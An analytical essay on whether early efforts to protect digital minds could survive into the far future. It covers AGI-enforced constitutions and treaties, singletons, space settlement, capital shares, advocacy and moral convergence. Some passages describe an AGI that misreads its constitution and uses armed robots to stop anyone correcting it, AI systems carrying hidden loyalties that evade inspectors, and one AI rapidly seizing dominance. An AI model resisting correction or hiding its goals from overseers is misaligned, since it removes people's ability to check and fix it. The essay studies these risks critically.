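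Foreign powers have ended many regimes by invading them or outcompeting them. A singleton has no foreign powers to fear, unless it meets aliens.

Rulers also die. They can hand power to children or allies, but much changes with each handover, and a long period includes many of them. A digital mind need not age. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind or training an AGI to imitate his personality closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of Stalin. Without outside interference, such a regime might have avoided a succession crisis for as long as its computers ran.

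Internal rebellion has been possible partly because no government could watch everyone. Karnofsky points out that if there were digital people (people who exist as computer programs), whoever controlled the server running their virtual environment could monitor and control everything about them. The environment could reset itself whenever some key feature changed, such as who was in charge. Anyone suffering inside it would have no way to leave or tell outsiders.

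A regime might not need this much surveillance. Most new minds after AGI would probably be AI systems, and their makers would choose their preferences. MacAskill therefore thinks that the subjects of a future dictatorship would be more likely to support it sincerely than to hate it in secret. Parents might eventually choose the preferences of biological children too. Existing people could also edit their own minds. A religious zealot might choose to become permanently certain of their faith, and social pressure could lead many others to do the same. In a society that profited from digital labour, citizens might make themselves permanently certain that the workers feel nothing.

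Values could become fixed without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, the ability to design the next generation could end it, because each generation would pass on its own opinions intact.

New technology is the remaining cause. Printing presses, guns and factories upset existing powers, and nobody could plan for inventions that didn't exist. These surprises would stop at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it could, and would become rarer well before then as fewer discoveries remained. Better forecasting would also help leaders avoid blunders, and advanced technology would protect them from droughts, epidemics and shortages.

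The argument works by eliminating possible causes of regime collapse, so it depends on the list of causes being complete. Historians know some of the reasons human regimes fell, but nobody has seen an AI-run regime fall, and one might have weaknesses that no earlier regime had. A new singleton would also have to survive a period of rapid invention before reaching technological maturity.

MacAskill argues that a world government could extend its hold on power in stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". It might at first be secure for only ten years, but use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. If it had a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each stage, and each stage lasted twice as long as the one before, it would have a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 stages, or about 10 million years. If it instead faced a 5 per cent risk every decade,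 its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about 0.6 per cent. So a government doesn't need a complete plan for permanence at the start, but it does need to keep getting better at holding power.

### A constitution enforced by AGI

An authority can hold power without keeping its commitments. MacAskill summarizes the argument of *AGI and Lock-in* as a method for doing both. It starts with a hegemon, such as a country, company, alliance or world government, that wants to make some constitution permanent.

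1. The hegemon trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives that AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country directly. Alternatively, every military and police robot could be built to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building robots that don't, and to consult the AGI when the text is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
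4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check the current enforcers for drift.

MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant. If the constitution included the rule about digital minds, its enforcers could inspect data centres and shut down any program that broke the rule, and no future majority could quietly stop funding the inspectors.

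The storage and checking steps rely on digital error correction, which is the best-supported part of the scheme. The first step is currently the least secure because alignment training is unreliable. The second step turns a record of values into a government and is the most dangerous. An AGI that slightly misunderstood the constitution would command every armed robot and use them to stop anyone from correcting the mistake.

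### Hanson's doubts and Karnofsky's weak point

Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this may be the most important century in history because AI could automate scientific and technological progress. Part of his argument was that the resulting societies might become locked in, staying stable for billions of years. He later named this as one of the two weakest points in the series, describing his original treatment as "pretty hand-wavy" and lacking an in-depth technical report.

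A post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, had criticised the series on this point, leading to a brief exchange in the comments. According to Karnofsky, the criticism was about competition between societies. A government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad and has to negotiate under that threat. In Karnofsky's account of the critique, the population would expand until almost everyone had to work constantly to survive.

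Karnofsky accepts that technology seems less likely to remove this source of change than the others, but he thinks it might disappear anyway. If one developer built AI that automates research a few months before anyone else, it might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead in technology, and could consolidate power on Earth before others caught up. Or the major powers might foresee that danger and agree to divide up the galaxy.

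Karnofsky also responds that Hanson's future would itself be predictable. If competition never ended, the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings would probably come to fill the galaxy. Karnofsky sees three broad possibilities: governments lock in whatever they choose, competition leads to this predictable result, or the future stays open, perhaps because people set up safeguards to keep it open. He argues that this century could still be the most important one if its events decide which of these happens.

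That supports the importance of this century more than the value of early concern for suffering. If competition wins, something of great consequence will have been decided this century, but a rule about digital minds adopted in the meantime will still disappear. Karnofsky also says that most of the spirit of his argument survives without lock-in, because this may be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. People who work on s-risks can't give up lock-in as easily, because their case depends on effects that continue long after the transition.

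Karnofsky adds that societies opposed to lock-in would keep getting chances to change their minds, while a few years under a society that favoured it could make it permanent. If an open society had a 1 per cent chance per century of choosing lock-in, the average wait would be 10,000 years, but lock-in would eventually be almost certain. Early opposition would then only delay lock-in, unless the opponents built permanent safeguards. Early influence over which values the world locked in would be less affected, provided it survived until then.

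Hanson returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), written when MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out. He objects that MacAskill moves too quickly from immortality to permanent control. Immortal agents can compete indefinitely. Until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete. Immortality doesn't guarantee stable values either. Software can last forever, but it "consistently rots". Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal.

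These examples are better evidence against immortality alone than against the whole recipe, because a city can't bring back its founders to inspect the current council. Software is a closer comparison, since anyone can restore an old version exactly. People usually don't, because they want programs that work with new machines and do new things. A singleton could also come to prefer something new, and a perfect backup of its original values would be useless if it no longer wanted to consult them.

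Hanson concludes that the argument must depend on one power taking over the world. He says the only scenario MacAskill offers that seems remotely capable of this is "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he has long been sceptical of foom. MacAskill's later essay describes a less abrupt route. If AI made capabilities grow at an accelerating rate, a country or alliance's small lead could become decisive without any single system leaping ahead. The disagreement then depends on how fast growth would accelerate and whether followers could copy the leader's advances in time.

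Hanson also expects any power that dominated Earth's civilisation to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years. If so, no lock-in on Earth would be permanent, but one could still last until then.

In his book, MacAskill favours limits on competition between countries, and perhaps centuries of reflection, before humanity does anything irreversible. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to enforce those limits would also be strong enough to fix its own values in place, and he guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. The same objection applies to a world authority meant to protect digital minds from ruthless competitors.

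### How a lasting singleton could still lose early values

A singleton preserves the values it ends up with, but early actors may have had little say in those values. MacAskill's hopeful example is the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution. Those values have lasted, in modified form, for over 250 years. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and built AGI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas, the founders would have steered the far future in roughly the direction they wanted. But their influence would have depended on a race they could not have imagined, and if another power won, their constitution might have little lasting effect.

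The constitution of 1787 also protected slavery, which ended only after a civil war and amendments. An AGI that faithfully enforced the original text, consulting its framers whenever someone objected, might have preserved slavery too. Early actors who want to make their rule about suffering permanent this way would also preserve the rest of the document, so they are relying on the rest being good enough to keep.

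Even a secure authority may change its mind. A dictator could later give up power or reflect seriously on their values, and MacAskill accepts that a dictatorship might leave many futures open. He thinks extensive reflection is less likely there, though, because a dictator need never hear an opposing argument or justify anything to anyone. A constitution could also allow for its own revision. Suppose a world republic reviewed its rule on digital minds every thousand years, with a 2 per cent chance of repealing the rule if it was in force and a 1 per cent chance of adopting it if it wasn't. The effect of starting with the rule would shrink by 3 per cent at each review, and half of it would be gone after about 23,000 years. Early influence over this rule would therefore wash out even if the republic lasted a billion years and never lost power to a rival.

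Competition can also continue inside a singleton. Bostrom compares this to a liberal democracy, where people with very different goals live under one government. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, guaranteeing security and little else. It might even deliberately use evolutionary methods to increase diversity. Under such an authority, companies couldn't go to war, but they could still undercut one another by running cheaper, more miserable minds, unless protecting those minds was among the few things the authority enforced. Even then, as Hanson argued in his earlier essay on evolved values, selection would favour whoever was best at gaining the authority's support, and the winners might want those protections relaxed.

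Finally, a singleton may never form. Bostrom thought in 2005 that Earth-originating intelligent life would more likely than not form one eventually. He cites a long trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. The trend might continue because of better surveillance, reliable lie detection, or a catastrophe that frightened countries into cooperating, as the world wars did before the League of Nations and the United Nations were founded. But cryptography could make strong central control harder, and people might resist a world authority as too dangerous. The trend is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the European empires broke up in the same century that the United Nations was founded, and the number of independent states greatly increased.

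### What one authority would mean for suffering

A singleton would end large-scale conflict between powers, which is one possible cause of s-risks. For example, rival powers might threaten to torture digital minds that their opponents care about, and sometimes carry out the threat to remain credible. But the danger might be greatest while the singleton is forming. Bostrom warns that trying to create one by force while opponents still have significant power could be costly and risky, and that trying to prevent one can be too.

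The same authority would concentrate the power to cause harm. If a singleton goes bad, Bostrom writes, "a whole civilization goes bad". When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and its reformers can point to better societies elsewhere. None of that can happen under a bad singleton. A good singleton might preserve a variety of societies as a precaution.

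Some people think a divided civilisation would be worse. In a 2025 comment on *JordanStone's Quick takes*, an online discussion of the risks of settling space, Birk Källberg put the probability of an s-risk at almost 100 per cent in a large enough space civilisation without a controlling government. The probability could be that high even if each power were unlikely to cause vast suffering. If a thousand independent powers each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is over 99.99 per cent, but on average only ten would. A single authority with the same 1 per cent chance would create such suffering either everywhere or nowhere, so the expected share of the civilisation affected is 1 per cent in both cases. A single authority lowers that share only if it is less likely to create vast suffering than a typical independent power, or if it prevents conflicts that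 would have made things worse.

So it matters which part of the outcome an early actor tries to influence. Let S be the chance that a singleton forms, G the chance that it protects digital minds if it does, and M the share of minds that would be protected without one. The expected share of protected minds is

S × G + (1 − S) × M.

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 60 per cent, G is 50 per cent and M is 30 per cent. Making a singleton one percentage point more likely adds 0.2 points to the expected share. If G were only 20 per cent, the same change would subtract 0.1 points. Promoting or opposing a world authority therefore helps only if early actors can judge whether it would treat these minds better than many competing powers would, and they could easily get this wrong.

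Influence over who controls the singleton affects the outcome by changing G. In one hypothetical case, a broad, accountable coalition has a 75 per cent chance of taking control, and a small clique takes control otherwise. The coalition would have a 60 per cent chance of protecting digital minds, and the clique 20 per cent. G is then 50 per cent, as before. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the clique to the coalition adds 0.24 percentage points to the expected share. The formula leaves out deliberate cruelty. Including it would strengthen the case for keeping power away from a clique, given the traits that people who become dictators often have.

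Influence over what the singleton is bound to do has the largest effect in this example, because raising G by one point directly adds 0.6 points. A point of G may be much harder to gain than a point of anything else, so pursuing it isn't necessarily the best use of effort. But a ban on creating minds in severe distress might win acceptance from several contenders for power who agree on little else, and then it would matter less which of them won. MacAskill suggests that the world might at first commit only to some minimal moral norms, which could lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in. The wording of such a norm could therefore matter a great deal, because if it covered only minds that resembled human ones, later commitments might extend and entrench that exclusion along with the protection.

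## Could early influence last without a single world authority?

Early influence could last in a world of many powers if each power kept both its values and its share of resources. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly consider a single dominant institution in their Forethought paper, but they think values might even stabilise without much deliberate effort. They name four conditions that might together be enough: technology has matured, people no longer die of old age, anyone can easily give an AI system a stable goal, and AI systems gather resources equally well whatever their goals. They call this combination "not very unlikely". If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be 24 per cent.

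A power that met these conditions could still lose its territory to a neighbour. The risk depends largely on how hard territory is to take.

### Is territory in space easy to hold?

Defence dominance means that territory or resources are much easier to hold than to take. On Earth it has never lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found new weapons. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that settling space could make it permanent. If defenders still had the advantage at technological maturity, nobody could invent a weapon that reversed it.

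Millidge (2025), who warns that he is not a physicist, works through the physics of a war between two galaxies. He imagines a civilisation that fills the Milky Way and has to defend itself against an equally advanced one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. The attackers could combine lasers from many stars and destroy a planet almost instantly, with no warning. But they would be aiming by light that was already 2.5 million years old, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict where a star would be by then, but not where a habitat would be if it changed its orbit at random.

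A missile could correct its course on the way, but at 90 per cent of the speed of light it would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defenders would only need to push it slightly off course. Invasion ships would have to brake for thousands of years in view of the defenders, then fight an entrenched industrial civilisation with no help from home. Millidge concludes that conquest would use far more resources than it gained, so even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would leave neighbouring galaxies alone. He makes exceptions for attackers with an ideological hatred of their target, and for young civilisations that still cluster around stars and planets.

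Millidge deliberately leaves out spying, hacking and persuasion, and assumes that each civilisation is unified and corrects errors in its own values. This matters here because a civilisation could keep all its stars and still lose its concern for suffering if a neighbour persuaded it to change its values.

The defender's advantage is also smaller over shorter distances. Millidge thinks it would be only slight between neighbouring star systems, because attackers' information would be years old rather than millions of years old. The Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives defenders a larger advantage. For two systems that each have a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of solar panels orbiting a star, it guesses that a defender would need only a fifth of the attacker's energy, or perhaps a twentieth. Dust around the system would give early warning of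 an attack, repairs on the spot would take few resources, and the attacker would have to occupy the system as well as damage it.

Suppose the same ratio held for groups of any size. At five to one, a group with a sixth of all resources could hold out against everyone else combined. At 20 to one, it would need about 5 per cent. A determined coalition would defeat a group with 1 per cent in either case, but at five to one it would spend about 5 per cent of all resources to win that 1 per cent. Small groups would therefore be fairly safe from neighbours who only wanted their resources, but much less safe from neighbours who hated their values.

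### Who would get which stars?

In an essay about spreading values, published on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik says that today's values will very likely be lost to random change or Darwinian competition. But Tomasik adds that they could survive without a single world authority if space is large enough for separate regions to act on their own values without being taken over. Each region would then need only a reliable way to preserve its goals.

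Separate regions would also spread the risk of failure, because some could keep a commitment to digital minds even if others dropped it. They would lose this advantage if they all ran copies of one AI system, since the same flaw could affect them all.

If star systems are easy to hold, how people first divide them up matters a lot. MacAskill accepts that owners might later sell or give away some systems, but thinks the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. Of the methods he considers, "finders keepers" would give the most to the groups with the most power when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A more principled procedure could still go badly if its principles were wrong, for instance if it gave nothing to digital minds.

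Suppose a coalition that wants to protect digital minds has 10 per cent of the world's people, 3 per cent of its wealth and 30 per cent of its launch capacity. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the coalition might get about 3 billion if the stars were auctioned, 10 billion if they were divided equally among people and 30 billion if whoever reached them first kept them. To get 10 billion at auction, it would have to more than triple its wealth.

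The allocation could also come with conditions, such as a ban on running minds in severe distress. But the physics that protects a settler from invasion would also protect a settler who broke the ban, so the ban would have to take effect before the settlers left. MacAskill expects the first probes to carry an AGI that builds local industry, so the parties could insist on inspecting that AGI's goals before launch.

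Rob Wiblin, in a 2026 talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, infers from Millidge's analysis that a few million years of space settlement could fix who owns what for billions of years afterwards. The post *3 stages of competition* puts the decisive contest earlier. Its guess is that events on Earth will settle about 70 per cent of the long-term future and control of the Sun's energy the other 30 per cent, with almost nothing left for the race between the stars. In one plan for building a Dyson swarm, 99 per cent of the mining happens in the last four of 31 years, so a builder who started slightly earlier could end up far ahead. A commenter objected that no serious rival would wait even a year to start. If the post is right, early values would influence the galaxy mainly through whoever controlled the Solar System, possibly a single power.

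Shares would be much less stable if attack were easier than defence. The strong could keep taking territory from the weak until one power held everything or the survivors made peace. New systems may be hard to hold even if mature ones are easy to defend. *3 stages of competition* suggests that a settlement would be vulnerable for about 20 years, until it had built a basic Dyson swarm, and that a rival might arrive only a few years after the first settlers. Groups that refused to fight, or devoted many resources to protecting vulnerable minds, could lose many systems in that period.

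### Treaties enforced by AGI

Powers that can't or don't want to conquer one another could make binding agreements instead. An AGI-enforced constitution doesn't require a world government. MacAskill points out that two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, as long as every military and police robot in both countries obeyed it.

Each country would also have to inspect the other's AI systems and confirm that they were loyal to the treaty rather than to the government that built them. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. If a new government then denounced the treaty, its army would refuse to break it.

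Both sides might sign a treaty because wars and arms races consume resources. Suppose each of two powers expects an arms race to use up 10 per cent of its resources. One will sign a peace treaty only if it bans distressed digital minds, and the ban would take 1 per cent of the other's resources. Even if the second power were indifferent to such minds, it would be much better off signing. Since both powers would then give up resources to humane treatment, neither would gain on the other by being crueller, although a third power outside the treaty might gain on both.

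This would turn a temporary bargaining position into a lasting rule, because the robots would go on enforcing the ban even if the power that had demanded it later became weak. But the protected minds would not be parties to the treaty, so if the text allowed both governments to amend it by agreement, the ban would last only as long as at least one of them wanted it. MacAskill thinks some AGI-enforced treaties would probably appeal to both sides, though not necessarily ones that last forever.

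Verification is the weakest part of the plan. A country that hid one robot factory, or planted a secret loyalty in an AI system that inspectors missed, could gain a large advantage over a rival that kept the agreement. Inspectors would have to detect goals that a capable system was trying to hide, and current methods can't do this reliably. Signatories 100 light years apart would also have to wait a century for each report.

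### Could owners keep a constant share?

Influence might also last through ownership. *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) starts with a simple model in which whoever controls resources now also controls what those resources produce. Owners who reinvest everything keep a constant share, while owners who spend lose ground. Patient owners eventually hold almost everything, and after that a 1 per cent share stays at 1 per cent. Christiano is interested in which values control the resources, regardless of who legally owns them.

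The model doesn't describe the past, since the distribution of wealth 1,000 years ago had little predictable effect on the world today. Christiano thinks this is because people are the most important resource, and no generation can control the next. If machines did nearly all the work, this might change in several ways.

| Why owners lose influence today | What machines could change |
|---|---|
| Each generation only partly shares the values of the last | Owners could choose the values of new machines |
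| Most income goes to wages, so 1% of capital earns only about 0.3% of world output | Owners of 1% of the machines would also earn 1% of the income from labour |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines might win political rights and defend the values they share with their owners |
| Owners die, and their managers have somewhat different aims | A machine manager could share its owner's values exactly and never need replacing |

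Christiano calls the conclusion "plausible though very far from certain". *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, presents a more recent version of the argument. Trammell and Patel point out that hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, which limits how far the rich can get ahead by accumulating capital. Robots would remove that limit by supplying the hands as well. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that the argument rests on the unstated assumptions that everyone will respect property claims forever and at any scale, and that people will still control their own investments when machines can outthink them. It also depends on governments not redistributing wealth on a large scale.

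Tomasik makes a different objection, that actual shares would not stay constant. Some people invest in Google, and others in Pets.com, an online shop that soon collapsed. Christiano conceded this when a commenter raised it, and said the argument implies only that shares stay constant in expectation.

Suppose a group owns 1 per cent of the world, and each century its share either doubles or vanishes, with equal probability. After six centuries, it has a one in 64 chance of owning 64 per cent and a 63 in 64 chance of owning nothing. Its expected share is still 1 per cent, so by the usual definition its early influence hasn't washed out, even though the group has almost certainly lost everything.

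Investors could reduce this risk by buying a small piece of every company. Tomasik doubts that this would keep everyone's share equal, because some investors would still bet on particular firms, and ordinary people can't buy into many new ventures. Influence also comes from connections that nobody can buy through a fund, such as a college friendship with a future president.

Random losses don't undermine Christiano's claim about expected shares. If accidents destroy 1 per cent of everyone's property each year, everyone grows more slowly but their shares stay the same. If the losses go to lucky finders instead, a group with 1 per cent of the machines will own about 1 per cent of the finders.

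Targeted losses are a much more serious problem. When a commenter mentioned the world wars, Christiano replied that destroying half of all capitalists at random would leave each one's expected share the same. Tomasik answers that losses in war aren't random, because people with similar values tend to live near one another. Germany's losses in the Second World War were partly caused by the Nazi regime's values. Countries may also unite against a power close to dominating them all, or rush to join it. And a majority that wants to redistribute the wealth of a rich minority will do so if it can.

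Christiano also acknowledged that if 10 per cent of people held some value, everyone else might work together to eliminate it, and that the arrival of machine intelligence wouldn't prevent this. Even a small risk of this kind adds up. If the protectors of digital minds faced a 1 per cent chance each century of losing everything to a hostile coalition, beyond the risks other owners faced, half their expected share would be gone after 6,900 years.

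Tomasik still thinks that if the competing values stay fixed, a group's expected control over the far future is roughly proportional to its power now or in the near future. Present efforts could then have a large expected effect even if nobody could predict the course of events. Tomasik worries more that the values might change. Owning 1 per cent of the galaxy in a thousand years would do little for digital minds if the owners had stopped caring about them.

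### Movements that recruit their successors

People without much wealth or territory might hope that their influence will spread from person to person. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Tobias Baumann considers efforts to spread concern for all minds that can feel. Baumann accepts that human values form a chaotic system, but argues that advocacy's effect needn't shrink and might even grow, because new activists may recruit others. Baumann isn't sure whether growth or decline is more likely.

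Whether early influence lasts depends on how many successors each activist recruits. Suppose a campaign adds 100 activists, and each activist in every generation recruits an average of 1.1 successors. The added group will number about 260 after ten generations and about 4,500 after 40. If the average is only 0.9, the group will shrink to about 35 after ten generations and to one or two after 40. Nobody can measure recruitment accurately enough to tell these cases apart far in advance, and the rate would probably change many times.

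Growth also has to stop somewhere, and a head start may disappear when it does. A movement of 1,000 people might double every 25 years at first, then slow as it approaches a ceiling of a billion. If a campaign doubled its starting size, the movement would reach each later size 25 years sooner. The gap between membership with and without the campaign would grow for nearly five centuries, peak at about 170 million, and then close as both approached a billion. The campaign's effect would be temporary unless something made the difference permanent before the gap closed.

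Growth in absolute numbers isn't enough if a rival grows faster. If two movements start out equal in size, and one doubles every 25 years while the other doubles every 20, then after two centuries the first will be 256 times larger and the second 1,024 times larger. The slower movement's share of their combined membership will have fallen from 50 to 20 per cent. After another two centuries it will be below 6 per cent.

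Baumann takes seriously the possibility that values return to an equilibrium, as an ecosystem might after a disturbance. Advocacy can provoke opposition that cancels it out. For instance, the Westboro Baptist Church's hostility towards gay people may have created more gay rights activists. Most causes people campaigned for in the past no longer matter. Technology may also shape values more than persuasion does. Slavery, for example, may have ended because industry made it unprofitable.

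Baumann replies that concern for suffering provokes less opposition than most causes, since few people see it as a threat to their own values. This may be true of a small movement that demands little of others. A movement that tried to ban a profitable kind of digital labour would probably meet much stronger resistance. Baumann also cites the rise of democracy, feminism and anti-racism as evidence against a stable equilibrium. These changes show that values can move a long way, but economic and technological change could have moved the equilibrium itself, and campaigners could have mainly affected how soon each society reached the new one.

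Baumann's best reply is that the people a movement recruits could help shape pivotal events over the coming decades and centuries, such as the development of advanced AI. If some of them helped write an enforceable treaty or the rules for dividing up the stars, their work could outlast the movement.

### What could a lasting minority achieve?

A minority might prevent much more suffering than its size suggests. Baumann points out that most people care only a little about farm animals, yet many societies stun animals before slaughter and have basic welfare laws. Baumann thinks these measures prevent a large fraction of the suffering that would otherwise occur. If the easiest measures do the most good, the first small amount of concern prevents more suffering than any equal amount added later. Technology could let the same concern prevent even more suffering. For example, cultured meat might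 give people the meat they want without slaughter.

The same example shows how little easy measures can achieve. Factory farming is still horrific, as Baumann says, and the number of animals killed has grown several-fold since 1970, so total suffering can rise even if each animal is treated less harshly. Concern also has to be consistent. Many people who love dogs and cats do nothing for pigs, and a minority that protected only digital minds with friendly faces might leave most of the suffering unaddressed.

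If a small share of the world's resources is enough to do most of the good, a minority needs to avoid losing its share, not just keep the same share on average. Suppose a group protecting digital minds could prevent 60 per cent of all suffering whenever it held at least 1 per cent of the world's resources. With a steady 1 per cent share, it would prevent 60 per cent of suffering indefinitely. If its share instead had an equal chance of doubling or vanishing each century, its expected share would still be 1 per cent, but after six centuries it would prevent less than 1 per cent of suffering on average. Such a minority should spread its investments widely and avoid gambling on dominance.

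A group with 1 per cent of the stars could directly protect only the minds that live there, and would have to bargain to help the rest. Wiblin notes that a civilisation that objected to something another was doing could probably stop it with fewer resources through negotiation or trade than through war. MacAskill argues that any dictatorship loses the chance for people with different moral views to gain by trading with one another, so a world of many powers may have an advantage here.

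Trade works best when the minority cares a lot about something that costs the majority little. Suppose using humane digital workers instead of miserable ones would cost each owner 0.5 per cent of their income. A minority with 1 per cent of the world's income could pay this cost for everyone else and keep about half its income. If the cost were 5 per cent of each owner's income, the minority's entire income would cover only about a fifth of the total.

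Paying every year would also slow the minority's growth, so its share would shrink if its rivals reinvested their income. The effects of a single purchase could last longer. The minority might pay for research into workers that are just as productive without distress, or give up some of its claim to the stars in return for a permanent clause in an AGI-enforced treaty.

Some ways of spreading values make such bargains harder to reach. Christiano has argued that rival groups promoting their own values may cancel one another out, and would do better to cooperate. Baumann replies that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, so the contest is rarely zero-sum. In a note that now opens his essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik disagrees with the essay insofar as it encourages groups to push their own values instead of cooperating, and says the case for compromise is stronger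 than it first seemed.

Bargaining is also risky, because if a minority is known to pay generously to prevent suffering, an unscrupulous power could threaten to cause suffering in order to be paid. The minority could reduce this risk by paying only for improvements on what others would have done anyway, and by refusing to pay anyone who adopted a cruel practice to get paid. But it would then have to work out what a distant power would have done without the offer, and that power would have a strong incentive to misrepresent this.

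## Would reflective agents come to care about suffering anyway?

In the bargains that a minority might strike to protect digital minds, everyone else's values stay roughly the same. But agents with plenty of time and intelligence might think hard about their values and change them. Reflective convergence is the tendency of agents who start with different values to reach similar ones after extended, well-informed reflection. If it is strong enough, early influence disappears even without war, copying errors or loss of resources, because agents end up with the same values wherever they started.

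### How reflection could erase a head start

Suppose an early campaign raises the share of powerful agents who care about digital minds from 30 to 40 per cent, and that every powerful agent then reflects for a thousand years. Let c be the chance that an agent who cared at the start still cares at the end, and d the chance that an agent who was indifferent at the start has come to care. The campaign changes the final share by

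0.10 × (c − d).

If c is 0.9 and d is 0.6, three of the ten percentage points remain. If c and d are equal, none remain. With or without the campaign, 95 per cent of agents care if both values are 0.95, and 5 per cent care if both are 0.05.

If reflective agents would all come to care about suffering, the campaign is unnecessary, apart from any suffering it prevents during the thousand years. Someone who expects this should mainly try to ensure that agents reflect before making irreversible decisions. If reflective agents would all become indifferent instead, the campaign is futile. Someone who expects that outcome would want protections that bind later agents whatever they come to believe, but would also have to explain why their own concern deserves more trust than the judgment of every better-informed agent.

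Few people can be sure which of these to expect. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to convergence on concern, 20 per cent to convergence on indifference, and 30 per cent to the case where c is 0.9 and d is 0.6. The campaign's expected effect is then 0.9 percentage points, which is 70 per cent less than it would be if convergence were impossible. This reduction doesn't grow with the horizon. Reflection alone would make early influence wash out only if convergence were close to certain.

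People would also have to be motivated by the moral views they converge on. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think it unlikely, even under favourable conditions, that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. A surprising number of people who read early drafts believed that even a global dictator had a good chance of doing so. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish people who want to do whatever is best from people who want particular things that they believe are best. Someone of the second kind who likes helping the poor will keep doing so after learning that something else matters more.

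### Would different agents reach the same values?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, better thinkers should make fewer moral mistakes, just as they do in arithmetic. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bostrom's speculation that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the job. Advanced AI might do philosophy far better. Each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. Better knowledge would also settle many factual disputes that look like moral ones, such as disputes over the effects of legalising euthanasia.

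On one version of realism, goodness is a property of experiences that we notice directly, so having a good experience inclines us to believe that it is good. If badness works the same way, any agent capable of severe pain would learn that pain is bad by feeling it. But the agent might not learn that it should care about anyone else's pain, and an AI that felt nothing could not learn in this way that pain is bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in the general view but don't think anyone should be confident in it.

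Even if there are no moral facts, agents could still converge because they resemble one another. Christiano expects people's long-term values to favour reflection and to be fairly similar after it. *Against moral advocacy* (Christiano, 2013) concludes that changing society's long-term values, for example by making people care more about animals, is probably not a reasonable goal. Christiano finds it far-fetched that such a change would last, but his main objection is that success wouldn't be particularly desirable.

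Part of the argument is that some of our values deserve more loyalty than others. Christiano is more willing to accept values that depend on being human than values that depend on a particular childhood, and least willing to accept values that depend on today's blood sugar. If later agents reflected carefully and dropped one of Christiano's concerns, that might show that the concern was an accident of upbringing. Losing early influence would then be less regrettable, but this doesn't make the influence less likely to last. The argument applies only if later agents have reflected, and people who are certain that suffering matters may not regard that conviction as an accident.

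Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that shared human values are precise enough to make people's views converge. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. To want the same future, they would still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which of a vast range of unfamiliar experiences are best. If no facts settle these questions, the two could reason without error and still want very different futures. They could also disagree about how to reflect, for instance how much weight to give their first intuitions when these conflict with a simpler theory.

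People's values may look similar today because nobody has reflected for very long. Two walkers who leave the same spot can be at most 20 metres apart after walking ten metres each, but if their directions differ by only ten degrees, they will be about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Future people could also alter their own minds, or take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities, which would give their values many more ways to diverge.

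Some evidence suggests that the values people reach through reflection depend on where they start. Baumann observes that people often adopt the values they meet first, or those of people they respect, so what they endorse after reflection depends on the order of events. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* raises the possibility that even a single person has no definite set of ideal values. If small changes in the definition of "perfectly wise and informed" would lead someone to adopt very different values with equal confidence, nothing about that person settles which set is really theirs.

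Tomasik explains why agents might converge on intelligence but not on morality. All agents have to survive in the same physical world, so those who misunderstand it tend to fail. He sees no similar pressure pushing them towards what he cares about. He compares the history of ethics to changing tastes in fashion, music and theology.

These doubts are strongest when applied to Moorhouse and MacAskill's question of whether the future will achieve most of the value it could. Avoiding vast suffering may require agreement on only a few points, which could be among most people's top priorities, whereas reaching a nearly ideal future may require agreement on dozens of fine points. So someone could accept the case against convergence on an ideal future and still think it fairly likely that reflective agents would want to prevent the worst suffering.

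### Would agents act on what they concluded?

Internalists about moral motivation say that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to doing it, while externalists say that a person can hold the belief and not care. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on either view, agents could fail to do what is right. If externalists are correct, everyone might learn that digital minds suffer terribly and carry on as before. If internalists are correct, people who suspect that the truth would demand a lot of them have a reason to avoid learning it.

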